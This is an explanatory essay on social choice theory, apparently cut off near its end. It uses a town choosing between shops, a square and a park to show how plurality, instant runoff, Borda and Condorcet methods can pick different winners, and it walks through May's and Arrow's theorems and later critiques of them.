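# Why polls return the most popular answer and not the one that best satisfies a group: the limits of aggregating opinions

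## What a poll counts and what "best for the group" can mean

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' votes, preferences or judgements into one decision. It began in eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of picking a winner. Its modern form dates from the mid-twentieth century, when the economist Kenneth Arrow stopped comparing particular methods and asked which general conditions any method could satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field now spans economics, political science, philosophy, mathematics and computer science, and its topics range from elections and committee votes to the measurement of poverty.

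In a simple poll, each person names one option, and the option named most often wins. Theorists call this plurality rule, and in elections it is also called "first past the post". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes it as by far the most common voting procedure despite its many flaws, and attributes this in large part to its ease of use.

When a poll offers three or more options, most of the group may prefer one particular alternative to the most popular answer. Whether that is a failure depends on what "best for the group" means, and there are several reasonable but competing definitions.

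### A hundred residents and an empty site

A town owns an empty site and asks 100 residents what to put on it. The *options*, meaning the things the group chooses among, are A, a row of shops; B, a market square; and C, a park. Each resident has a *ranking*, an ordering of the options from most to least preferred. Everyone's rankings together form a *profile*:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
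|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (shops) | B (square) | C (park) |
| 35 | C (park) | B (square) | A (shops) |
| 25 | B (square) | A (shops) | C (park) |

A *voting rule* is a fixed procedure for choosing an option from a profile or from other kinds of ballots. Plurality rule counts only first choices. A has 40 first choices, C has 35 and B has 25, so A is the *plurality winner* and the town builds shops.

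If residents chose between two options at a time and voted as they really feel, the square (B) would beat both of its rivals, even though it came last in the poll. It would beat the shops by 60 to 40, because the 35 park supporters would join the 25 people whose first choice is the square. It would beat the park by 65 to 35, because the 40 shop supporters would join those 25. Three quarters of the residents have the square as their second choice, but a ballot with room for one name doesn't record second choices.

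An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*. Here the poll picks A, which beats C but loses to the Condorcet winner. Borda pointed out in the 1780s that the plurality winner can even lose to every rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voting methods gives an example with 21 voters, whose first choices split 8, 7 and 6. The candidate with 8 loses to each of the others by 13 to 8, and the candidate with 7 loses to the one with 6, also by 13 to 8, so the majority ranks the three candidates in the reverse of the poll's order.

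Collecting whole rankings helps only if the counting rule uses them well. *Instant runoff*, which many Americans know as ranked-choice voting, works in rounds. If more than half the voters rank one option first, it wins. Otherwise the count drops the option with the fewest first choices, moves each of its ballots to the next option on that ballot, and repeats. In the town, B has the fewest first choices, so it is dropped first. Its 25 ballots move to A, and the shops still win, by 65 to 35 over C, even though the residents ranked every option.

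The count uses a voter's second choice only after eliminating that voter's first choice. B's support is in the second choices of the A and C voters, but the count eliminates B before it reaches them. A two-round election, like the one France uses to choose its president, would end the same way, because with only three options, eliminating the weakest is the same as keeping the top two.

The *Borda count* uses every position on every ballot. An option earns one point for each option that a voter places below it, so with three options a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. B gets 125 points, 50 from its 25 supporters and 75 from everyone else. A gets 105, 80 from its 40 supporters and 25 from B's supporters. C gets 70. Adding up an option's votes in its head-to-head contests gives the same total. B, for example, took 60 votes against A and 65 against C. The Borda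 count therefore reflects the size of each win or loss, while Condorcet's method considers only who won.

### Vote splitting

Suppose a developer proposes a fourth option, A2, the same row of shops with the parking behind it instead of in front. Of the 40 residents who want shops, 22 prefer A and 18 prefer A2. The other 60 care little about parking, and all of them rank A just above A2. The park (C) now wins with 35 first choices, against 25 for B, 22 for A and 18 for A2, even though 65 of the 100 residents still rank it last.

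This is called *vote splitting*. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne, so the two Republicans together had about three fifths of the vote. The majority seems to have lost because it split its vote, but the totals can't prove this because they don't include second choices, and some of Zimmerman's voters may have preferred Martin to Dunne.

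In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for whether similar options distort a result. Two options are *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one of them from the ballot never changes the result, except that the remaining clone may win if the removed one would have won. Plurality rule fails this test because a clone can take votes from the option it resembles.

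Berker and colleagues note that the Borda count fails in the opposite direction, because a clone helps the option it copies. In the town's vote, adding A2 makes a first choice worth 3 points, and the totals become A 187, B 185, C 105 and A2 123. Without A2, B led A by 20 points. Now A leads by 2, because A2 sits just beneath A on most ballots and A gains an extra point on each of them. Under the Borda count, a developer who wanted the shops built could therefore improve their chances by submitting two versions of the plan, though doing so in a simple poll would hurt them.

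Instant runoff passes Tideman's test. In the four-option town, it drops A2 first and transfers those 18 ballots to A, which brings A back to 40. The count then runs as before, and A wins. The square still loses, because instant runoff resists clones but does not always elect the Condorcet winner. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, which use more elaborate counts, do both.

Exact clones are rare in a large electorate, though, because someone will almost always rank a third option between them. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close a pair is to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank the two side by side. He proves that with four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all lose their guarantee of independence from clones, however small that share is.

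Suppose 8 of the 18 residents who favour A2 rank the square (B) second, ahead of A. Instant runoff still eliminates A2 first, but A now rises only to 32 votes, while B rises to 33. A is eliminated next, and B beats C by 65 to 35. If A is removed from the ballot and A2 stays, all 40 shop supporters vote for A2. B then has the fewest votes and is eliminated, and A2 wins. With those eight voters ranking the square second, whether the town gets a square or shops depends on whether one of two nearly identical plans is on the ballot.

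To see what happens in practice, rather than what can happen, Delemazure looked at ballots from Scottish local elections, rankings from experiments with small deliberating juries, and the marks of figure-skating judges. Near-clones were common in some of these settings. The closer a pair came to being exact clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner, especially under rules that pass the exact test. Tideman's criterion is therefore a decent guide to which rules resist vote splitting in practice, even though its guarantee covers only exact clones.

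### Why two options are easier

With only two options on the ballot, these troubles disappear. A voter's first choice also reveals their second, no third option can draw votes away, and plurality rule, instant runoff, the Borda count and a head-to-head vote all pick the same winner. May (1952) gave a further reason to trust such a vote in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proving that majority rule is the only rule that meets four modest conditions.

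The setting is spare. Each person prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent, and the group's result is X, Y or a tie. May's conditions are these:

- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats people equally, so that if two of them swap ballots the result stays the same (*anonymity*).
- It treats the options equally, so that if everyone reverses their vote the result reverses too (*neutrality*).
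- It responds to support: if X is winning or tied and somebody moves towards X, then X wins outright (*positive responsiveness*).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers were equal and the rule chose X, neutrality would require it to choose Y when every vote was reversed. But reversing every vote leaves both numbers unchanged, so the rule would have to give two results for the same count. Equal numbers must therefore mean a tie. If one person then moves towards X, positive responsiveness makes X the winner, and each further vote for X keeps it there. Neutrality means the same holds for Y, so majority rule is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

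Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, shows that none of the four conditions is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that breaks it and keeps the other three. Counting one person's vote double breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for X breaks neutrality, which may be what a group wants. For example, a jury that needs a large majority to convict favours acquittal on purpose. If the group can act only when it is unanimous, a single extra vote no longer breaks a tie. A rule that adopts both options whenever the vote is tied doesn't give a single result.

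May thought the argument would extend to longer lists, since a group's choice from a longer list could be built from its choices between pairs. This works in the town, where majorities prefer B to both A and C, and A to C, giving the order B, A, C. Arrow objected that majority choices between pairs need not form an order. Majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a *majority cycle*, in which no option beats both of the others. He added that with more than two options, plurality rule and the Borda count also satisfy May's conditions, so the theorem singles out one rule only when there are two options.

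According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voting methods, Robert Goodin and Christian List proved in 2006 that if each person may only name one option or abstain, conditions like May's single out plurality rule for any number of options. This is a defence of the ordinary poll, since it suggests that counting the names is the fair way to use ballots with one name on them. The town lost information about its voters' other preferences by using a ballot that let them name only one option.

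Two limits remain even with two options. One is that somebody has to choose the options. If the town had offered only shops and a park, the shops would have won a fair vote by 65 to 35, and nobody would have learned that a square would beat both.

May's theorem also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose the town holds a yes-or-no vote on letting shops open late. Fifty-one residents would find it slightly convenient, and 49 live next door and would lose sleep. Late opening wins by 51 to 49. If the convenience is worth 1 to each person who gains and the lost sleep costs each neighbor 10, the total gain is 51 and the total loss is 490. Majority rule still meets all four of May's conditions, because none of them concerns how much each person gains or loses.

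This can't happen when everyone has the same amount at stake, because the larger side then also has more to gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice, majority rule produces the highest possible total benefit in that case. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes are unequal, a weighted vote does so if each person's weight is proportional to what that person stands to gain or lose. With those weights, late opening loses by 490 to 51. Finding out the weights is a separate problem, since people would have to report them.

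### Four meanings of "best"

The shops won the poll, but most residents prefer the square to the shops, so either could be called the right answer. "The square is better for the group" can mean at least four things.

It can mean that B is the Condorcet winner. The appeal of this standard is stability. Whatever anyone proposes in its place, a majority will vote to keep the square. Sometimes no option qualifies, because of majority cycles, but the more interesting objection applies even when one does. It comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, and it starts from an example that Condorcet himself published in 1785, with 81 voters:

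| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | X > Y > Z |
| 1 | X > Z > Y |
| 29 | Y > X > Z |
| 10 | Y > Z > X |
| 10 | Z > X > Y |
| 1 | Z > Y > X |

X beats Y by 41 to 40 and Z by 60 to 21, so X is the Condorcet winner. Saari sets aside a block of 30 voters, ten each with the rankings X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Each option is ranked first, second and last ten times, so the block seems to give no reason to favour any of them. He also sets aside three voters whose rankings form the reverse cycle and balance in the same way. Y is clearly ahead among the remaining 48 voters, of whom 28 rank Y > X > Z and 20 rank X > Y > Z. X wins the full contest only because the block of 30 contains 20 voters who put X above Y and 10 who put Y above X.

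The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voting methods calls this the most persuasive argument against always electing a Condorcet winner. It isn't decisive, because the 20 people in that block do prefer X to Y, and a defender of Condorcet can fairly ask why other people's views about Z should cancel out their view on X and Y. But the argument shows that a one-vote majority can rest on something other than the group's settled preference for the winner.

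"Best" can also mean the highest Borda count, which rewards an option for ranking high on many ballots. Saari favours it, and in his example it picks Y, by 109 points to 101. Its weakness is that a third option with no chance of winning can change which of two others ranks higher. If 60 people rank X > Y > Z and 40 rank Y > Z > X, a clear majority puts X first, but Y wins the Borda count with 140 points to 120 for X and 40 for Z. Z cannot win, because all 100 people prefer Y to it, yet if Z is removed, X beats Y by 60 to 40.

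A gap of two places on a ballot can reflect any strength of preference. Defenders of the Borda count would argue that the 40 showed how much they dislike X when they ranked it below even Z. These voters may dislike X strongly, or they may find all three options much alike and have ranked them only because the ballot required an order.

Measuring the feeling itself requires *utility*, a number for how much a person values an option, which reflects the strength of their preferences as well as the order. An option's *welfare* is the sum of everyone's utilities for it, and the third meaning of "best" is the highest welfare. This standard properly accounts for the neighbours who lose their sleep. It can also be harsh, because the sum doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. If a plan gives 99 residents a benefit of 1 each and the remaining resident a loss of 90, total welfare rises by 9 and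 the plan counts as an improvement, whether or not the 99 compensate the one.

Adding utilities also assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, so he built his framework on rankings alone.

Under the fourth meaning, the best option is the one that gives its worst-off person the most utility. Economists call this *maximin*. It is a version of a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended, although he applied it to basic goods such as income and liberties, not utility. Suppose every resident's last choice is worth 0 to them and their second choice is worth more. Thirty-five residents rank the shops last and 65 rank the park last. Nobody ranks the square last, so it is the maximin choice.

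The trouble with maximin is that it allows no trade-offs. If one plan gives 99 residents a utility of 10 and the last resident a utility of 1, and another gives everybody 2, maximin picks the second plan. Ninety-nine people lose 8 each so that one person can gain 1, and total utility falls from 991 to 200. Maximin would make the same choice if the group had a million members. The usual refinement, which compares the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, doesn't change the result because there is no tie here.

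Maximin also tends to produce ties in large groups if last choices are always worth 0. If even one resident ranks the square last, all three options have a lowest utility of 0, and maximin alone can't separate them. The refinement breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst-off residents, which favors the square because it leaves only one person at 0, while each of the others leaves dozens.

The four standards also require different information. The Condorcet winner and the Borda count require only rankings. Maximin requires comparing how well off different people would be, such as whether one resident would be worse off with the shops than another would be with the park. Welfare requires comparing gains and losses between people, such as whether one resident would lose more than another would gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice treats these two kinds of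 comparison as separate assumptions, and a person can consistently accept either one and reject the other.

### What the rankings leave open

In the town, the square is the Condorcet winner and also wins under the Borda count and maximin, but it need not be the best option for welfare.

Suppose every resident's first choice is worth 10 to them and their last choice 0, and assume for now that these numbers mean the same for everyone. If a second choice is worth 8, the square gets 250 from the 25 residents who rank it first and 600 from the 75 who rank it second, for a total welfare of 850. The shops get 400 from their own supporters and 200 from the square's supporters, for a total of 600. The park gets 350. The shops win the poll, so welfare is 250 lower than it would have been with the square.

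If a second choice is worth 1, the square still gets 250 from its own supporters but only 75 from everyone else, for a total of 325. The shops get 425 and the park gets 350. The shops, which won the poll, are now the best option, and the square falls to last place, even though 65 of the 100 residents prefer it to the park.

| A second choice is worth | Shops (A) | Square (B) | Park (C) | Highest welfare |
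|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 600 | 850 | 350 | Square |
| 5 | 525 | 625 | 350 | Square |
| 3 | 475 | 475 | 350 | Shops and square tie |
| 1 | 425 | 325 | 350 | Shops |

If a second choice is worth *s*, the shops score 400 + 25*s* and the square scores 250 + 75*s*. The shops lead when *s* is below 3, the two tie at 3, and the square leads when *s* is higher. Every row of the table uses the same 100 rankings, so each resident's order of preference and every head-to-head result stay the same.

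The row for 5 is equivalent to the Borda count, since its totals of 525, 625 and 350 are five times the Borda totals of 105, 125 and 70. Counting Borda points therefore amounts to assuming that everybody's second choice lies exactly halfway between their first and their last. That is a defensible guess about people one knows nothing about, but it would be wrong for residents who see the square as a feeble compromise.

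No rule that uses only rankings can therefore guarantee the option with the highest welfare. It must pick the same option from this profile whether second choices are worth 8 or 1, and in one of those two towns that option will be wrong. Some wrong picks lose a larger share of the available welfare than others. Picking the shops when second choices are worth 8 gives 600 out of a possible 850, or 71 per cent. Picking the square when they are worth 1 gives 325 out of a possible 425, or 76 per cent. Somebody who had to choose between shops and square from the rankings alone, and wanted to limit the worst proportional loss across these two cases, would build the square. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best available welfare and the welfare of the option the rule picks. It can be used to compare rules even when nobody knows what a second choice is worth.

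## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

In the town, head-to-head votes gave a clear answer, the square. They don't always give one. Suppose the same 100 residents had these rankings instead:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A (shops) | B (square) | C (park) |
| 33 | B (square) | C (park) | A (shops) |
| 32 | C (park) | A (shops) | B (square) |

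Now 67 residents to 33 prefer the shops to the square, 68 to 32 prefer the square to the park, and 65 to 35 prefer the park to the shops. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is the *Condorcet paradox*, which Condorcet published in 1785. No option is a Condorcet winner, and whatever the town builds, about two thirds of the residents would prefer the same alternative.

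A poll would not show this. The shops win it with 35 first choices. They also win an instant runoff, which drops the park and moves its 32 ballots to the shops. They win the Borda count too, with 102 points against 101 for the square and 97 for the park. Yet 65 residents would still vote to replace the shops with the park.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

Meetings often settle a choice among three options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. When majorities cycle, the person who sets the order can pick the result:

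| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops against square | Shops, 67 to 33 | Shops against park | Park, 65 to 35 |
| Square against park | Square, 68 to 32 | Square against shops | Shops, 67 to 33 |
| Park against shops | Park, 65 to 35 | Park against square | Square, 68 to 32 |

Whichever option the chair holds back for the final vote wins by about two to one. The residents vote on only two of the three pairs, so they may never notice the cycle, as Mackie points out in *Democracy Defended*.

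Residents who know each other's rankings can resist the chair. If the chair holds back the park and everyone votes for their favorite in each round, the 35 people who like the shops best get their last choice. They do better to vote for the square in the first round, where it then beats the shops by 68 to 32 before going on to beat the park. But a chair who expects this can still get the park by holding back the shops instead. Everyone can work out that the shops would beat the square in the final but lose to the park, so the opening vote between square and park is in effect a choice between shops and park, which the park wins by 65 to 35.

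Real policies often differ in several ways at once, such as spending on parks and spending on roads. The options then fill a plane, or a space with more dimensions, and cycles become much harder to avoid. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that cycles then generally spread over the whole space, so that a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. The proof makes two weak assumptions, that a small change in policy makes only a small difference to how much each person likes it and that no two people's preferences match exactly over any small region. McKelvey added that the votes can even lead to options that everybody likes less than some alternative.

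A council of three shows how. Ann's favourite budget is 10 for parks and 10 for roads, Ben's is 16 and 10, and Cara's is 10 and 16. Each of them prefers whichever budget lies closer to their own favourite, measured in a straight line. The current budget is 12 and 12, and the chair makes four proposals in turn:

| Parks, roads | Distance from Ann's favourite | From Ben's | From Cara's | Votes for the change |
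|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | (current budget) |
| 13, 13 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Ben, Cara |
| 13, 8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 | Ann, Ben |
| 8, 8 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | Ann, Cara |
| 17, 17 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | Ben, Cara |

Each budget beats the one above it by two votes to one, and the council finishes with a budget that all three members like less than the one they started with.

The theorem does not apply if there is a point that no other point beats, but such points are rare. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, give the condition, which goes back to Charles Plott. A line is a *median line* if no more than half of the favourite points lie on either side of it. When preferences depend on distance, as they do here, a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. On the council, the three sides of the triangle joining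 the members' favourites are all median lines, and no point lies on all three, so every point can be beaten.

Feld and colleagues also explain why real chairs have less power than this. To steer the votes, a chair has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to vote sincerely at every step, even when they barely care about the difference. British and American parliamentary practice also normally brings the existing policy into the voting last, so a proposal can pass only if a majority prefers it to that policy. Under that rule, Ann, Ben and Cara would all vote to keep 12 and 12 rather than adopt 17 and 17. McKelvey proved that a path of votes exists, but it may be very long. If the median lines all pass close to one another, moving policy away from the centre takes an impractical number of votes or wild swings from one side to the other. Feld and colleagues therefore expect most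 outcomes to lie near the middle.

### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better, and he required it to produce a full group ranking, not just a winner. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, describes the ranking as a contingency plan that lets the group move to the next option if the top one turns out to be impossible.

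Some notation makes the theorem exact. Number the people 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y if person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y if person i strictly prefers x. R and P without a subscript stand for the group's preferences in the same way. A procedure f turns each profile into a group preference, R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ). In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the theorem gives, Arrow's conditions are these:

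- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works whatever people prefer. In symbols, f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n rankings, ties allowed.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It is complete, so that x R y or y R x for every pair, and transitive, so that x R y and y R z together imply x R z.
- *Weak Pareto*: the group respects unanimity. If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y.
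- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person always gets their way. There is no person k such that x Pₖ y implies x P y for every x and y in every profile.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y. Take two profiles with results R and R′. If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree about x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree about x and y.

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting violates social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count violates independence. Copying one person's ballot violates only non-dictatorship.

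### The proof

The shortest way to prove Arrow's theorem is to assume that a procedure meets every condition except non-dictatorship and then find the dictator. The first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) does this by following one option, b, as people move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top.

1. If everybody ranks b either first or last, the group must rank b first or last too, even if people are evenly split. Suppose it did not. Then the group would place some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some option c. Now let everybody move c above a. Because b sits at one end of every ballot, this changes nobody's order of a and b, or of b and c. By independence the group still places a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it places a at least as high as c. But everybody now prefers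 c to a, so by weak Pareto the group must put c strictly above a, which is a contradiction.

2. Start with everybody ranking b last, so that by weak Pareto the group does too. Then let people move b from last to first, one at a time in order of their numbers. Once they have all done so, the group must rank b first. Some person's move is therefore the first to change where the group places b. Call that person k. By step 1, b can't stop halfway, so it jumps from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. Call the profile just before k's move L, because the group ranks b last, and the profile just after it F, because the group ranks b first.

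3. Person k dictates between any two options a and c other than b. Take profile F and let k move a above b, so that k ranks a > b > c. Let everyone else put a and c in any order they like, while leaving b at the same end of their ballot. Everybody now orders a and b as they did in L, so the group puts a above b. Everybody orders b and c as they did in F, so the group puts b above c. By transitivity the group puts a above c, whatever the others think about those two options. By independence, it does so in every profile in which k prefers a to c.

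4. Person k also dictates between b and any other option a. Repeat the argument with a third option, c, in the place of b. It produces somebody who dictates over every pair that doesn't include c, and so over a and b. That person must be k, because between L and F only k's ballot changed, and yet the group's order of a and b reversed.

The table sets out the profiles that step 3 compares:

| Profile | People before k | Person k | People after k | Group |
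|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | b first | b last | b last | b last |
| F | b first | b first | b last | b first |
| Step 3 | b first, a and c in any order | a > b > c | b last, a and c in any order | a > b > c |

Unrestricted domain does its work throughout, because the argument needs all of these profiles to be possible.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem guarantees that each procedure breaks one of the conditions in at least one profile. It does not establish how many profiles cause trouble or how serious the trouble is, so some rules can still be better than others. Arrow later said that most systems do not work badly all the time, and that he had proved only that all of them can work badly at times. Pairwise majority voting fails to give a ranking only in profiles with cycles or certain ties. Plurality rule can miss a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle, as it did in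 the original town.

The theorem is not an argument for dictatorship either, since a dictatorship meets the remaining conditions only by ignoring everyone else whenever the dictator has a preference. Arrow's "dictator" is also a narrower idea than the word suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article describes a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Under majority voting Zelig is always on the winning side, and so counts as a dictator on that committee without deciding anything.

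Few critics object to non-dictatorship. Weak Pareto seems equally uncontroversial, although the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain together conflict with letting each person's own preference decide some private matters. Most of the debate has been about the other three conditions and Arrow's decision to use only rankings.

### Do all rankings have to be possible?

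Arrow required an unrestricted domain because a group chooses its procedure before it knows what its members will want. The condition is stronger than necessary when the group knows something about those preferences in advance. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the procedure doesn't have to handle people who prefer a smaller slice.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that majority cycles cannot occur if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be arranged on one line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. People who differ only over how much to spend on a project, or how far left or right a candidate should be, may well have preferences like this.

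The town's original profile is single-peaked, with the square between the shops and the park, because nobody ranked the square last. If the residents line up in that order by first choice, with 40 for the shops, 25 for the square and 35 for the park, the two people in the middle both favour the square. This is why the square beat each of its rivals head to head. The poll still chose the shops, even though preferences were single-peaked, because the shops had the most first choices.

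Black's general result is that with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. If a rival option lies to the right of that favourite, the median voter prefers the favourite, and so does everyone whose own favourite is the same or further left, because the rival is further away in the same direction. These voters are more than half of the total. The same reasoning covers rivals on the left.

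Single-peakedness also excludes cycles. Preferences over any three options on the line are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two, which can't happen in a cycle. If nobody is indifferent, an odd number of people can't tie, so the majority comparisons form a complete ranking and majority voting avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem.

With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority preferences from forming a consistent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article gives the example of two people who rank C > A > B and B > C > A. Their preferences are single-peaked when the options are ordered B, C, A. They tie on A against B and on B against C, but both prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin remedied this by adding a "phantom" voter, a fixed imaginary ballot that makes the number of voters odd.

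The residents in the cycle can't have single-peaked preferences. When three options are arranged on a line, nobody with such preferences ranks the middle one last. But 33 residents rank the shops last, 32 the square and 35 the park, so none of the three can go in the middle.

This avoids Arrow's impossibility, but only under narrow conditions. The impossibility returns if people might rank even three of the options in any order. The options must also lie along a single line. Ann, Ben and Cara each had a favourite budget and liked others less the further they were from it, but the majority preferences still cycled because the budgets varied in two dimensions. Some political theorists hope that discussion can bring a group's preferences closer to a single line.

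### Does a group need a consistent ranking?

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard for individuals to groups. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems confused, but a group's majorities contain different people each time. Arrow replied that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. The cycle in the town supports him, because without transitivity the result depended on the order in which the chair called the votes.

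Plott showed in 1973 that path independence requires less than Arrow had assumed. The group's strict preferences must be transitive, but not its ties. Some procedures meet this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions. For example, a group could prefer one option to another only when every member does, and treat all other pairs as tied.

This rule would work poorly for a town. All three options in the cycle would tie, which sounds fair, but the square and the park would also tie if 99 residents preferred the square and one preferred the park. Allan Gibbard proved that every procedure of this kind has a set of people whose preference prevails when they all agree, and any one of whom can stop the group from ranking two options the opposite way. If the set contains everybody, the group can hardly ever decide anything, and if it contains one person, that person is a dictator. Buchanan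 may be right that groups have no duty to be consistent, but relaxing the consistency condition this far does little to help them choose.

### Which alternatives are irrelevant?

Independence is the condition critics most often reject, and Arrow's own defences of it were weak. He argued that if a candidate dies after the voting, the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But in that example an option disappears while preferences stay the same, whereas independence compares profiles in which preferences differ. He also argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available.

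Mackie, a political theorist, objects that this confuses two kinds of irrelevance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the 2000 American presidential election. When a procedure compares George W. Bush with Al Gore, independence excludes voters' preferences about Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it also excludes their preferences about Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and those preferences were as easy to observe as any others.

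A better defence is that independence prevents vote splitting. Maskin, an economist, accepts this but argues that the condition is stronger than it needs to be for that purpose. Suppose 45 people rank x > z > y and 55 rank y > x > z. The Borda count gives x 145 points, y 110 and z 45, so x wins. If the 45 move z to the bottom and rank x > y > z, the totals become 145 for x, 155 for y and 0 for z, so y wins. The switch violates independence because nobody has changed how they rank x relative to y.

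Maskin thinks the switch is reasonable because where people rank z indicates how strongly they feel about x versus y. Suppose a person's utilities for the three options are three numbers, and an outsider has no reason to expect any option to get a particular number. If z ranks between x and y, the gap between x and y is the highest number minus the lowest, but if z ranks below both, the gap is only the highest minus the middle. So on average, people care more about the difference between x and y when they rank z between them.

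Maskin's *modified independence* allows for this by letting the group's order of x and y depend on how each person orders them and how many options that person places between them, but on nothing else about the ballots. Plurality rule and instant runoff fail even this weaker condition. The Borda count meets it because the difference between the points a voter gives to x and to y depends only on how many places separate them.

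Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only procedure that meets modified independence, unrestricted domain and five mild conditions. Three of these, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, extend May's conditions for two options. The fourth requires the result to vary continuously with the share of people who hold each ranking. The fifth, *ranking consistency*, requires that if a population is divided into parts and the procedure gives every part the same group ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking also comes top for the whole population.

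How much ranking consistency restricts the possible procedures depends on the number of options. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs procedures for three options that meet modified independence and the other standard conditions but are far from the Borda count. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that for a finite group with four or more options, the Borda count is the only procedure that satisfies modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition.

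This result replaces an impossibility theorem, but it doesn't settle which procedure a group should use. Maskin's protection against spoilers covers an option that takes first choices away from a similar one. It doesn't cover the developer's trick in the town, where adding a second version of the shops lifted the original above the square under the Borda count. That happened because 22 residents ranked the copy between the shops and the square, and modified independence lets a procedure treat the extra place as a sign of stronger feeling. The Borda count also lets one person who ranks x two places above y cancel out two people who each rank y one place above x. Maskin notes that none of the conditions mentions such comparisons between people, which emerge only when the conditions are combined. Someone who doubts that a place on one ballot is worth the same as a place on another still has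 a reason to reject the result.

### Are rankings enough?

People often summarize Arrow's theorem as showing the impossibility of doing too much with too little information. Sen addressed the lack of information by extending Arrow's framework to include utilities, under various assumptions about how to measure them and compare them between people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article gives an example of what rankings leave out. Peter is very rich, Paul is desperately poor, and a proposal would move a little of Peter's money to Paul. If their fortunes were swapped, the same proposal would take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one. If both want more for themselves, Paul is in favour and Peter is against in both cases. A procedure that uses only rankings, and treats every pair of options alike, must therefore produce the same result for both transfers.

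Maskin defends Arrow's restriction to rankings on practical grounds. An observer can test whether a person prefers x to y by offering the choice, but no similar test shows how much more the person likes x. Choices between lotteries can produce numbers, but those numbers reflect attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference. Even with only two options, people have a reason to exaggerate their utilities, whereas under majority rule they can do no better than rank the two honestly. These are serious obstacles to collecting utilities, but they don't make strength of preference irrelevant to what is best for a group, and Maskin's own case for the Borda count depends on inferring it.

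### Does the popular will mean anything?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used these results to attack what he called populism, the view that elections reveal the will of the people and that policy should follow it. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, finds two arguments in the book.

One argument rests on Arrow's theorem. Different rules can produce different winners from the same set of rankings, and nobody can check which winner is the true one without using another rule. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of rule as much as on the voters. Riker called such outcomes "arbitrary", meaning that they can't be the one correct reflection of people's preferences, not that they are random.

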